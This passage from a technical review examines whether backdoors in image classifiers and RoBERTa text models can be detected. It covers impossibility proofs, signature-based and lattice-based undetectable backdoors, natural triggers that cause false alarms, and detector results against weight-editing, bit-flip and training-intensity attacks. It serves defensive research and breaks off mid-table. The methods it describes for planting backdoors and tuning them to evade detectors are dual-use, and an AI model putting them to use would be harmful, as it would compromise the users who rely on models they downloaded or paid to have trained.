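Detection can be modeled as a guessing game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker poisons the training set. If so, each training example comes from the attacker's distribution P_b with probability γ, and otherwise from the clean distribution P₀. A model is then trained on this set by a standard method. The detector gets the model and some extra clean examples, and must guess whether the training set was poisoned. Always guessing "clean" gives an error of 0.5, so a useful detector must do better than that. A *universal*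 detector keeps its error below some level α for every permitted pair of P₀ and P_b.

The attacker's data must differ substantially from the clean data, or detection would be trivially impossible. Pichler and colleagues measure the difference by *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same example. The researchers allow every pair of distributions with a distance of at least 1 − β, so β = 0.1 means a distance of at least 0.9.

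The proof then makes the detector's job easier than it really is. It allows the detector to see the whole training set and to know the clean distribution exactly. If even this detector fails, a detector that sees only the trained model must fail as well. The result depends on |X|, the number of different examples that could possibly occur. If |X| is infinite, no detector can guarantee an error below 0.5. If |X| is finite, the number of training examples N has to satisfy

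N ≥ ln(2α)/2 + √[ (ln 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) · ln(1/(2α)) ]

With a million possible examples, β = 0.1 and a permitted error of 10%, N must be at least 401, which is easy to achieve. But a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values with 256 levels each, so there are 256^150,528 possible pictures. The smallest allowed N then has more than 181,000 digits, while ImageNet has about 1.3 million training pictures.

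An artificial example shows how such a detector can fail. Suppose every possible picture is equally likely in the clean data, and the attacker secretly picks a tenth of them and draws the poisoned examples only from those. Each poisoned example looks ordinary. The only clue is that examples repeat slightly more often than expected, but there are so many possible pictures that repeats almost never occur.

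This example also shows how much a detector must do under the theorem. Real clean data consist of photographs, which are a tiny and highly structured part of all possible pictures, and a defender knows roughly what they look like. The definition also doesn't require the poisoned data to produce a working backdoor, a requirement that Wang and colleagues' argument for MM-BD relied on. Detecting only backdoors that work is easier than the detection task in the theorem.

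Pichler and colleagues give a small example of an attack that succeeds and evades detection. The clean data are points in a plane, in two classes centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The detector measures every point along one fixed direction and uses a standard statistical test to check whether the results look clean. An attacker who knows the direction can shift the poisoned points and swap their labels so that the measurements keep the same distribution. With 150 training points and a poisoning rate of one half, the test gave a p-value of 0.24, far too high to raise an alarm. The attack succeeded because the detector was fixed and the attacker knew it in advance.

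They also prove that detection is possible when the number of possible examples is small enough. With ten possible examples, 50,000 training examples, a poisoning rate of 10% and β = 0.1, their second theorem guarantees that some detector with access to the training data has an error of at most 1%.

They conclude that a detector has to rely on assumptions about the attacker, whether stated or not. This supports the case for learned detectors as much as it supports the sceptics, because choosing which backdoors to put in the shadow models is one way to make such assumptions. Similarly, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) shows that nobody can distinguish a backdoor in a poisoned training set from a naturally occurring feature without some knowledge of how the clean data are structured. The "intrinsic" backdoors that Wang and colleagues describe come from such natural features.

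### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) construct particular backdoors and prove that finding them would require breaking well-studied cryptography.

Their first construction can add a backdoor to any classifier without any training data. It uses a *digital signature*, a short code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a component that treats one part of the input as the message and another part as a possible signature, and overrides the classifier's answer if the two match. In a picture, the signature could go into the lowest bits of some colour values. Signatures of 512 bits are common, so at most 512 of the 150,528 values would have to change, each by one level out of 256, which nobody would see.

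An ordinary picture has practically no chance of containing a valid signature of itself. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody without the secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original give different answers. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (*one-way functions*). Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

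This holds even for someone who can read all the weights. No efficient search can therefore reconstruct the trigger, because finding the backdoor would mean finding an input on which the two models differ. Any pattern such a search did find would also work on the original classifier. A user who reads the weights might still spot the component that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide from such a user. They show that for some signature schemes a network of about four layers could do the checking inside a larger one, and they don't claim that this would be undetectable. A user expecting a standard ViT-B/16 could notice the extra parts, as with the separate network that Tang and colleagues attached.

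The second construction is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and all the training data, but it only covers very simple networks. One of them computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

and so sorts inputs into two classes, according to whether the sum is positive or negative. The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training only chooses the weights wᵢ. The attacker follows this procedure exactly but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden regularity, which depends on a secret key.

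Suppose that for some input the expression gᵢ · x + bᵢ equals 0.1, so the cosine is cos(2π · 0.1) = 0.81. Adding the key to the input moves the expression by about half a unit, ignoring whole units, which don't change the cosine. The expression becomes 0.6, and cos(2π · 0.6) = −0.81. The same happens to every term in the sum, whatever the weights are, so the sum changes sign and the input changes class. To tell the attacker's random numbers from those an honest trainer would use, a detector would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are too hard for any efficient algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a more common type of network with one hidden layer, based on a different hardness assumption.

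Goldwasser and colleagues conclude in their introduction that under standard cryptographic assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". That is broader than what they prove about a defender who can read the weights. Both of the simple networks in that proof keep a random first layer, whereas training changes all the layers of a ResNet or a vision transformer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept for that reason. It also requires an attacker who can choose the random numbers when training begins. Someone who downloads a finished ImageNet classifier and spends an hour altering it has to start from existing weights, and the user may be able to compare the altered model with a public original.

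### Does the worst case matter in practice?

The usual reply to such results is that they concern the worst case. A proof that some backdoor escapes every detector doesn't show that the backdoors people actually plant will escape. Pichler and colleagues accept this. They write that their result doesn't rule out detection in specific scenarios, and they cite successful detectors in the literature as evidence that it can work. They also complain that almost all papers on defences test only backdoored models and omit the false positive rate, so some of those successes may be less impressive than they look. None of the theorems covers an ImageNet transformer that somebody backdoored with photographs of faces and a fixed patch.

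However, attackers can also read papers about detectors and adapt their attacks to them. Shen et al. and Berta et al. each made their own detectors less effective by adjusting the attacker's training to evade them. Pichler et al. describe the field as a game of cat and mouse between attackers and defenders, and the theorems of Goldwasser et al. give a reason to think that defenders can't count on winning it. A detector that catches standard attacks is still useful against someone who runs published code, but much less useful against someone who has first tested the backdoor on that detector.

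### Protecting the user without a verdict

Users who can't trust a detector could instead try to make any backdoor harmless without knowing whether one exists. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one such method, adding random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the model's answers, so that small changes to the input have little effect on the result. They prove that this works against any backdoor, including undetectable ones, as long as the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does.

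The user therefore needs to know roughly how large the trigger could be. Averaging over noise is better suited to faint triggers than to visible patches, which require far more noise. Lv and colleagues' trigger covered a sixteenth of the picture, which is 9,408 of the 150,528 colour values at 224 × 224 pixels. If it changes each of them by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the total change, measured as a distance, is √(9,408 × 0.25) = 48.5. Noise ten times that size would change every value in the picture by about 1.25, more than the whole scale, leaving nothing recognisable.

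Another option is further training on clean pictures, which weakened Liu and colleagues' backdoor when it updated enough of the backbone. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can't be a general solution. They prove that an attacker can turn any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives exactly the same answers and that ordinary further training can't change, however long it continues. A user adapting such a network to a new task would probably notice that it never improved, but a user who only wanted to remove a possible backdoor might not.

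*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) addresses users who build their own classifier from a downloaded backbone. It aims to train a clean model even if the backbone, the user's new dataset or both contain a backdoor, so the user doesn't have to determine whether the backbone is safe. Most detectors for finished models don't account for the possibility that the user's own pictures are poisoned. But the user must have a dataset for the new task and be willing to train on it, so the method doesn't suit somebody who wants to use a 1,000-class ImageNet classifier exactly as it is.

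A customer who pays a company to train a model could check the company's work by repeating it. With the same data, code and random numbers, an honest training run should produce nearly the same weights, and a backdoor added afterwards would show up as a difference. But repeating the training takes as much computation as the original run, which defeats much of the purpose of paying somebody else. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss an alternative in which the company supplies a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed procedure. Checking the proof takes the customer little work, but producing it takes the company considerably more work than the training itself.

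In both cases the customer has to control the training data and the random numbers. If the training pictures contain triggers, repeating the training faithfully will reproduce the backdoor. Repeating it with tampered random numbers will do so too, as Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction shows, so the customer has to supply the numbers or make sure that they are really random. The customer also has to know which training procedure to ask for, and Goldwasser and colleagues say that their arrangement doesn't extend easily to a company hired for its expertise. If a classifier was trained on private medical records, the user can't repeat the training, and Lv and colleagues designed their attack for such models.

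## Do clean large classifiers set off false alarms?

A detector may raise a false alarm if a clean model has a natural trigger, a small patch that sends most pictures to one class. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), Tao, Cheng and colleagues found a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, that made the ordinary VGG16 classifier from PyTorch's website assign 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures to one class. The trigger they show for comparison, which an attacker had planted in another ImageNet model, covers about 48 × 48 pixels, or 4.6%.

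### Natural triggers in ordinary models

The search works like Neural Cleanse's, except that it treats size differently. Neural Cleanse charges the same for every extra pixel. Tao and colleagues use a penalty of the form

k · (size / limit)^b, with b greater than 1

With k = 1 and b = 10 (invented values), a patch at half the limit adds 0.001 to the loss, a patch at the limit adds 1, and a patch 20% over it adds 6.2. The search can therefore use the allowed space almost freely but can't go far beyond it. The limit comes from planted triggers of the same kind, and a natural trigger counts only if it is within that limit.

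The comparison between 0.9% and 4.6% is a little unfair because an attacker chose the larger size, while a search produced the smaller one. The same search on the backdoored model might have found a much smaller pattern that worked as well as the attacker's. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, states that natural triggers are smaller than planted ones. That may be true of the triggers attackers use, but a detector compares the patches it reconstructs.

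The evidence that natural triggers are common is stronger. The researchers examined 20 ImageNet classifiers, picked at random from 36 on PyTorch's website, along with 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 14 text models. For each image classifier, they tried five or six random target classes. On the ImageNet models, almost all the patches that had to work on pictures of every class succeeded more than 80% of the time. These patches could be as large as planted triggers, so 0.9% isn't a typical size. The researchers found 315 natural triggers in total, with at least one in each of the 54 models. Since the target classes were random, small triggers probably exist for a large share of the 1,000 classes.

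Tao and colleagues think natural triggers come mainly from the training data. They trained three CIFAR-10 models on different random selections of 80% of the training pictures, and the triggers they found were mostly blue in all three. A trigger from one model worked on the others between 81% and 96% of the time. Architecture also matters. Triggers from a ResNet-50 rarely worked on a vision transformer, but one from the transformer worked 80.4% of the time on the transformer and 72.4% of the time on the ResNet-50. It apparently transferred because it contained recognisable features of the target class, whereas the ResNet-50's trigger looked like random pixels. The transformer was trained on CIFAR-10 and the main experiments used convolutional networks, so these results don't show how small the natural triggers of an ImageNet ViT-B/16 are.

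If natural triggers come from shared data, a defender might recognise them by trying a reconstructed patch on other public ImageNet models. A natural trigger should often work on several of them, while a planted one should work only on the altered model. Tao and colleagues didn't test this as a detection method, and the poor transfer from the ResNet-50 to the transformer suggests the method would fail to recognise some natural triggers.

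An alarm caused by a natural trigger is only partly false, because anyone who finds the patch can use it just like a planted one. But the alarm wrongly indicates that somebody tampered with the model, and it doesn't help the user choose a safer one if most of the alternatives have the same weakness. Training the model to resist small changes to its input doesn't easily solve the problem. Among five ResNet-50s trained this way on ImageNet, only the most heavily protected one had natural patches larger than the limit, and its accuracy was 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for ordinary training.

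### Which tests natural triggers affect

Natural triggers are most obviously a problem for tests that compare a patch with a fixed size. K-Arm's limit for ImageNet models was 350 pixels, so it would pass the clean VGG16, whose patch covers about 480 pixels. But it would also miss the 2,300-pixel planted trigger unless the search found a smaller equivalent. Raising the limit to 500 pixels would make the clean VGG16 look backdoored. A search over all 1,000 classes could well find a smaller natural trigger than a search over five or six.

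Tests that compare classes within one model, like Neural Cleanse, are more likely to miss a backdoor than to raise a false alarm if most classes have natural triggers of similar size. No class in a clean model stands out, so the model passes, but a planted trigger has to be much smaller than all the natural ones to be noticed. Which error is more common depends on how much trigger sizes vary between classes, and five or six classes per model are too few to show that.

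Tao and colleagues also ran three existing scanners on the clean models. Neural Cleanse found 24 natural triggers, and Pixel, another reconstruction method, found 65. ABS, which stimulates individual neurons to identify likely target classes and then reconstructs a patch, found 53. These counts aren't false positive rates, because one model can have several triggers.

### A thousand chances for an outlier

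More classes also give a clean model more chances to produce an unusual score. Suppose that each class's score comes independently from a bell curve, and that a detector flags any class more than 2 standard deviations above the average. (Neural Cleanse's anomaly index uses the same cut-off.) A single clean class has a 2.275% chance of passing it, so the chance that at least one of K classes does is

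1 − 0.97725^K

| Classes | Chance of a false alarm with a cut-off of 2 | Average number of classes flagged | Cut-off that keeps false alarms at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 43 | 63% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 99% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 23 | 3.9 |

This problem alone would be easy to fix. Going from 10 to 1,000 classes only raises the cut-off from 2.6 to 3.9, and a strong backdoor could still exceed it.

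But real scores don't follow a bell curve. *L-RED* (2020), for example, scores a class by dividing 1 by the size of its reconstructed pattern. Sizes of 100, 50 and 25 give scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, so each halving raises the score by more than the last, and the high scores form a long tail. Xiang and colleagues model their clean scores with a Gamma distribution, which also has a long tail. If clean scores followed the simplest Gamma distribution, the exponential, an anomaly index with a cut-off of 3.9 would flag about 31 classes in an average clean 1,000-class model. Limiting false alarms to 5% of clean models would take a cut-off of about 12.9, compared with 6.4 for ten-class models.

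MM-BD's p-value accounts for both the tail and the number of classes, and *L-RED* uses nearly the same formula. Xiang and colleagues say that the threshold on such a p-value can in principle set the false alarm rate. In practice the rate is sensitive to small errors in the fitted curve, especially with many classes. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when p is below 5%, and 99.99% of the true curve lies below the largest score, but the fitted curve puts that share at 99.999%. With ten classes, p is 0.1% under the true curve and 0.01% under the fitted one, so the detector raises an alarm either way. With 1,000 classes, p is 9.5% under the true curve and 1.0% under the fitted one, so the error turns a clean verdict into an alarm.

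The scores aren't independent either. A patch that resembles fur may help push the model towards dozens of dog breeds. This makes false alarms less likely than the table suggests, but not by enough to matter. If the 1,000 classes formed 100 groups of ten, with identical scores within each group, a cut-off of 2 would still flag 90% of clean models.

Dependence among scores can also distort the fitted curve. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021) describes a detector for classifiers of three-dimensional shapes that computes one score for each source class. A backdoor can make several of these scores abnormally large, all for the same target class. If the detector excludes only the largest score before fitting the curve, the others stretch the tail and make the backdoor look ordinary. The same could happen in an ImageNet model if a group of similar classes all had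 extreme scores.

### Telling natural features from planted ones

Some natural triggers work because they resemble the target class. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean ImageNet model that classifies 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another kind of bird, when a 25 × 25 pixel patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak is added. The paper's method, also called EX-RAY, checks triggers that another scanner has already found. It treats a trigger as natural if the trigger consists of the features that normally separate the two classes.

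To find those features, it looks at a layer near the end of the network and searches for the smallest set of neurons that can turn either class into the other. If the model copies these neurons' values from juncos to hummingbirds, it should answer "junco", and if it copies them the other way, it should answer "hummingbird". The result is a mask M₁ with a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron. A second mask, M₂, does the same for hummingbirds with and without the trigger. The trigger is natural if

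sum of min(M₁, M₂) > 0.8 × the smaller of the two masks' sums

In an invented example with five neurons, M₁ is (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0), which adds up to 2.5. A natural trigger might give an M₂ of (1, 0.9, 0.4, 0, 0). The overlap is 2.3, which equals the smaller sum, so the masks match completely by this measure. A planted trigger might give an M₂ of (0, 0.2, 0, 1, 1), with an overlap of only 0.2 out of 2.2. EX-RAY also accepts a trigger as natural if each mask works in place of the other, because the search doesn't always find the same neurons.

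Liu and colleagues tested ABS on models from the second round of TrojAI, which have 5 to 25 classes of artificial traffic signs. When ABS looked for patch triggers, it flagged 218 of the 552 clean models (39%), and EX-RAY reduced this to 19 (3%). EX-RAY also reduced the number of backdoored models caught, from 254 of 276 (92%) to 198 (72%).

On ImageNet, ABS flagged 7 of 17 clean models from PyTorch as backdoored, so a detector can raise many false alarms on ordinary 1,000-class models. EX-RAY cleared all seven and still caught all seven backdoored models in the test. A much simpler method, which measures the distance between the model's internal responses to pictures with the trigger and to pictures of the target class, did the same. The test was therefore too easy to show that EX-RAY's more elaborate comparison is necessary, although the TrojAI results favour it.

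A later test used 17 clean ImageNet models and 17 backdoored by an attack that doesn't put a visible trigger in the poisoned training pictures. EX-RAY raised ABS's accuracy from 68% to 85% and cut its false alarms from six to three, which is still 18% of the clean models.

EX-RAY works best when natural triggers look like their target class, but some don't. The ResNet-50 trigger that looked like random pixels might fail the comparison and cause a false alarm. An attacker could also evade EX-RAY by planting a trigger made of the target class's own features. The banana-textured trigger that carried over to object detection might pass as natural this way.

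Reese and colleagues give the main evidence that natural triggers may matter less than these results suggest. They took each TrojAI team's best detector and counted the clean models that at least half of the teams got wrong. These made up 3%, 8%, 4% and 1% of clean models in image classification rounds 2, 3, 4 and 11. The round 2 figure is surprisingly low given that Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of that round's clean training models had natural triggers hard to tell from planted ones. The teams could tune their detectors on the training models, so they may have learned to discount natural triggers.

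Reese and colleagues also searched for patches on models from round 11. Large patches often succeeded, at about the same rate on clean and backdoored models. Patches with the size and position of a planted trigger succeeded more than 80% of the time only in backdoored models, and those that did often reproduced the planted trigger's effect. When the researchers excluded these, no patch of this kind passed 80%, while planted triggers nearly always worked. They conclude that natural triggers did not noticeably distort the competition's results.

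This is compatible with the VGG16 result. The TrojAI models classify artificial traffic signs, and those in round 11 were trained to resist small changes. Each patch also only needed to work on one source class, which should be easier than sending every ImageNet picture to one class. The TrojAI results show that natural triggers can be manageable when a team has plenty of similar models to practise on, which a user with one ImageNet classifier usually lacks.

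### Removing a class's own features

EX-RAY checks a trigger after a scanner has found it, whereas *Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (CSO) changes the search itself. Yang, Miller and Kesidis introduced CSO in December 2025 in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. It builds on the fact that a clean class can get an extreme score just because it is easy to recognise. A backdoor's target class gets its score from both its own features and the trigger, while a clean class has only its own features. If the search can't use a class's own features, clean classes should score low and the target class should still score high.

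In a linear model, this works perfectly. Suppose the target class's weights have length 3 along its own features and length 4 along the trigger, and these two directions are at right angles. The highest logit an input of length 1 can produce is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A clean class with very distinctive features might have weights of length 6 along those features, so it scores 6 and looks more suspicious than the target. If the input must be at right angles to each class's own features, the clean class scores 0 and the target scores 4.

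A deep network has no such clean separation, so CSO has to estimate it. From about ten clean pictures per class, it learns which internal features the model needs to recognise that class. It then penalises the detector's search for producing features similar to those. The researchers added CSO to several detectors, and the table gives the share of tests on clean models that ended in a false alarm. PT-RED is Xiang and colleagues' detector.

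| Models | Classes | MM-BD, without and with CSO | Neural Cleanse, without and with CSO | PT-RED, without and with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 14%, 4% | 28%, 30% | 38%, 28% |
| MobileNet, German traffic signs | 43 | 24%, 14% | 38%, 26% | 58%, 34% |
| ResNet-34, part of Tiny ImageNet | 40 | 22%, 12% | 90%, 72% | 0%, 0% |

CSO helped in most cases, and with MM-BD it also caught more backdoors in nearly every setting. But the figures don't show a simple effect of the number of classes. On the 40-class task, Neural Cleanse flagged nearly every clean model and PT-RED flagged none. The architecture also changes from row to row. Each row comes from only ten clean models, each tested five times with different random starting points, so one unusual model can move a figure by ten percentage points.

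CSO was also tested on two larger architectures, VGG-16 and a vision transformer, but only on CIFAR-10 and without pretraining. The results show how many backdoors CSO caught but include no false alarm rate, so its effect on false alarms in large classifiers is still unknown.

It also requires clean pictures, which MM-BD otherwise doesn't need. Ten pictures per class would mean 10,000 for an ImageNet model. Those are easy to get for ImageNet itself, but not for a classifier trained on private medical records. Fewer may be enough, since the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 was 8% with five pictures per class, though it rose to 30% with one. CSO also suppresses only features that appear in the clean pictures. A natural trigger that looks like random pixels may not resemble them, in which case the search could still find it.

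### What an alarm is worth

Even with a false positive rate as low as HTell's, most alarms are wrong if backdoors are rare. With a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 2%, an alarm is 49.5 times as likely for a backdoored model as for a clean one. If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, an alarm raises the odds of a backdoor from 1:999 to about 1:20, so about 5% of alarms are correct.

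If a user already had reason to put the chance of a backdoor at 10%, for example because the file came from an unknown account, the same alarm would raise it to 85%. But if the chance was 1 in 1,000 and the detector had a 12% false positive rate, as MM-BD did with CSO on the 40-class task, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct, even if it caught every backdoor.

A second detector would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first's. Two detectors with these 99% detection and 2% false alarm rates would both flag a clean model only 0.04% of the time, and about 71% of the models they both flagged would have a backdoor. But independence is doubtful, because a clean model with a strong natural trigger could set off both.

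If 1 model in 1,000 is backdoored, a single detector needs a false positive rate of about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be right. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, a researcher would need to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Tao and colleagues had 36 ordinary ImageNet classifiers to choose from on PyTorch's website. Researchers can make more by training public models a little further, as Hussein and colleagues did, but versions of the same model probably share many of its natural triggers, so they would be much weaker evidence than the same number of independently trained models.

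## Are backdoors planted with other data harder to detect?

A true positive rate applies only to the kinds of backdoor that researchers used to measure it. HTell's 99%, for example, comes mostly from models that Yu and colleagues backdoored by poisoning real training pictures. An attacker who has only unrelated pictures, or who edits the weights directly, may leave a weaker or different trace.

### Tests of Lv and colleagues' attack

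Lv and colleagues ran three detectors on models they had backdoored with unrelated pictures. They tried the first, Neural Cleanse, on ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with "ship" and "shark" as the target classes. They gave it the clean test pictures it needs. Neural Cleanse flags any class with an anomaly index above 2.

| Trigger size in pixels | Share of the picture | Index of the target class, CIFAR-10 | Index of the target class, CIFAR-100 |
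|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.6% | 2.39 | not tested |
| 6 × 6 | 3.5% | 5.05 | 2.48 |
| 8 × 8 | 6.3% | 0.98 | 2.36 |
| 12 × 12 | 14.1% | 0.71 | 1.86 |
| 16 × 16 | 25.0% | not tested | 1.50 |

On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse found the two smaller triggers and missed the two larger ones. On CIFAR-100 it still found the 8 × 8 trigger. Several of the values are close to 2, and each seems to come from a single model, so another training run could have changed some of the verdicts.

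The size of the trigger explains most of this. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that an unusually small patch can make the model predict, so large triggers are harder for it to detect, whatever pictures the attacker used. To measure the effect of the pictures, we would need to run the same test on models backdoored with the same triggers but using real CIFAR-10 training data. Lv and colleagues made such models to compare attack success rates, but don't report Neural Cleanse results for them.

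Unrelated pictures may still indirectly make backdoors harder to detect. They make small plain triggers less reliable, so an attacker without real data has a reason to use a larger trigger, which Neural Cleanse is more likely to miss.

The second detector was MNTD, which learns from shadow models. Lv and colleagues planted their backdoor in 256 clean CIFAR-10 models that MNTD's developers had released, and the released detector flagged 112 of them (43.75%). Because all 256 models then had a backdoor, this figure is a true positive rate. The test included no clean models, so it doesn't show how often MNTD would flag them at the same threshold. An alarm would be useful evidence if MNTD flagged 5% of clean models, but not if it flagged 44%.

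Lv and colleagues suggest that MNTD missed so many because a backdoor learned from unrelated pictures produces different internal features from those in MNTD's examples. This is plausible, but the models also differed in when they learned the trigger. MNTD's backdoored examples learned it while learning the task, whereas Lv and colleagues altered models that were already trained. Poisoning the same 256 models with the original data would have separated the two explanations. MNTD did detect Liu and colleagues' 2018 attack, which also works without the original data, but that attack uses pictures generated from the model, which may be closer to the original data than photographs from another task are.

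Lv and colleagues report 66.7% false positives for the third detector, ABS. This figure comes from one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. ABS flagged three of the ten classes, of which "ship" was the real target and the other two, "automobile" and "cat", were wrong. This isn't a false positive rate in the usual sense, because ABS correctly identified the model as backdoored.

The patches that ABS reconstructed for "automobile" and "cat" worked on 93.10% and 99.88% of pictures, compared with 94.82% for "ship". The automobile and cat patches were probably natural triggers. If the model already had them before the attack, ABS might have flagged the clean version too, but Lv and colleagues don't report running ABS on it.

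Screening incoming pictures, the user's other option, also worked poorly on these small models. STRIP distorts each picture in several ways and flags it if the model's answer hardly changes. It missed 96.05% of the pictures with triggers. Februus is designed to cut the trigger out and repair the picture. It reduced the attack success rate from 99.25% to 43.13%, but clean accuracy fell from 89.97% to 46.61%.

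### Why the ImageNet models may behave differently

Lv and colleagues didn't run any of these detectors on their ImageNet models, and the results on small models don't reliably predict what the detectors would have found. The ImageNet triggers covered 6.25% of the picture, the same share as the 8 × 8 trigger that Neural Cleanse missed with 10 classes but found with 100. If more classes always helped, Neural Cleanse should also find the ImageNet backdoors.

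Natural triggers are a reason to doubt that a search for small triggers would detect a backdoor planted with other data. Lv and colleagues started from PyTorch's VGG16, in which Tao and colleagues found a natural trigger of about 480 pixels. The planted trigger covers 3,136 pixels, so the backdoor would stand out only if the search found a much smaller pattern that also activates it.

Lv and colleagues also attacked the small and large models differently. They retrained only the last group of layers and the head of the CIFAR-10 model, but almost the whole network in the ImageNet models. The change in the ImageNet models could therefore be spread over many more layers, which might matter for detectors like FreeEagle and BARBIE that examine only the later part of the network.

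Yu and colleagues provide better evidence on small models. They tested the same attack on 22 ResNet-18 models, 10 for CIFAR-10 and 12 for German traffic signs. BARBIE and HTell-SIM caught all 22. HTell-SIM is a variant of HTell that compares a model's responses to random vectors with the average responses of known clean models. A similar variant of DQ, the older detector that looks for a high average weight in the last layer, caught all 12 traffic-sign models but only one of the 10 CIFAR-10 models. On 30 clean models, HTell-SIM raised three false alarms, the DQ variant eight and BARBIE nine.

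BARBIE's results were about the same as on ResNet-18 models with ordinary patch backdoors, where it caught 71 of 72 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 15 of 40 clean ones. Using unrelated pictures to plant the backdoor therefore doesn't seem to have made it harder for BARBIE to find. But Yu and colleagues used 24 new backdoored models and 10 new clean ones to set the thresholds for these tests, so we can't tell how well thresholds set on models with ordinary poisoning would have worked.

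We also don't know how well the standard version of HTell would have detected Lv and colleagues' attack. Yu and colleagues grouped it with *clean-label* attacks, in which poisoned pictures keep their correct labels. They used HTell-SIM because such attacks may not make one class stand out. But this attack does assign pictures with the trigger to the target class, so the standard version could have been worth trying.

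### Backdoors made by changing weights directly

An attacker who edits the weights needs no poisoned pictures. Yu and colleagues tested detectors on DFBA, an attack that finds a path through the network from input to output and changes the weights along it. Planting each backdoor took about 11 milliseconds. They made 64 backdoored models with DFBA, using ResNet-18 and VGG16 networks for CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs.

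They also tested two *bit-flip* attacks. Some models store each weight as an 8-bit whole number between −128 and 127 to save memory. In the usual binary format, the number 3 is 00000011, and flipping its first bit gives 10000011, which is −125. Flipping a single bit can therefore change a weight greatly, and an attacker may be able to flip bits in the computer's memory while the model is running. This differs from downloading an altered file, but the result is still a model with a few changed weights. The test included 40 backdoored models and 20 clean ones, all for CIFAR-10.

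The table combines the results for both networks and compares them with those for ordinary poisoning, for which Yu and colleagues used eight kinds of patch on the same two architectures. The first figure in each cell is the share of backdoored models the detector caught, and the second is the share of clean models it wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Ordinary poisoning (144 backdoored models) | Weight editing (64 backdoored models) | Bit flips (40 backdoored models) |
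|---|---|---|---|
| DQ | 63%, 5% | 52%, 3% | 60%, 0% |
| MM-BD | 55%, 18% | 3%, 19% | 43%, 10% |
| BARBIE | 98%, 40% | 100%, 45% | 100%, 15% |
| HTell | 99%, 3% | 100%, 0% | 98%, 0% |

The weight-editing column is the best test of whether a detector set up for ordinary poisoning can detect other kinds of backdoor, because Yu and colleagues kept the settings from their main benchmark. HTell passed easily. BARBIE also caught every edited model, but it flagged nearly half of the clean ones. DQ's average doesn't show how much its results differed by architecture. It caught all 32 edited ResNet-18 models but only one of the 32 edited VGG16 models. It was similarly weak on ordinary poisoned VGG16 models, so the cause is probably the architecture and not the editing.

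MM-BD's detection rate fell from about half of the backdoors to almost none. This may be because MM-BD looks for signs of overfitting to the trigger, and an edited model was never trained on the trigger.

The bit-flip results are a weaker test of the same question, since Yu and colleagues trained another 10 clean and 5 backdoored 8-bit models to set the thresholds. These attacks also suit HTell, because the easiest way to plant a backdoor with few flips is to change the last layer, which HTell examines. An attacker could instead leave that layer unchanged, and HTell detected few of the models that Yu and colleagues trained with it frozen.

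All of these models are small and have at most 43 classes. *Backdoor in Seconds* (2024) describes an attack that edits large pretrained image models without training or data, and reports that it works for classification, captioning and image generation. HTell's perfect score on edited ResNet-18 and VGG16 models may not carry over to such large models.

### How intensely the attacker trains

The attacker also decides how long to train, how much to change the weights at each step and how many examples carry the trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) found that these choices can affect detection in text classifiers even when the trigger and the data stay the same.

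Their main experiments started from RoBERTa-Base, a public pretrained language model with about 125 million parameters. They trained it for two tasks with two classes each, judging whether a film review is positive and whether a post contains hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They planted each kind of backdoor at three intensities:

- Moderate training, the usual setting, put the trigger in 3% of the examples and used a learning rate of 0.00001. (The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights.) Training stopped once the attack success rate reached 70%.
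- Conservative training put the trigger in only 0.5% of the examples and halved the learning rate. It stopped at the same point.
- Aggressive training kept the 3% but used five times the moderate learning rate and continued for 200 passes through the data.

All the resulting models had accuracy on clean inputs within about two percentage points of a RoBERTa-Base without a backdoor, so a user who measured it would have had no reason to suspect any of them. Their attack success rates were at least 74%.

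Yan and colleagues then ran three detectors. DBS and PICCOLO reconstruct a trigger from words. The third, Meta Classifier, is trained on simple statistics of each layer's weights in 100 example models, half of them backdoored with typical settings. The table gives the share of backdoored models each detector caught, averaged over the three kinds of trigger.

| Detector | Task | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
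|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | Hate speech | 57% | 90% | 43% |
| DBS | Film reviews | 37% | 60% | 24% |
| PICCOLO | Hate speech | 40% | 62% | 53% |
| PICCOLO | Film reviews | 0% | 2% | 31% |
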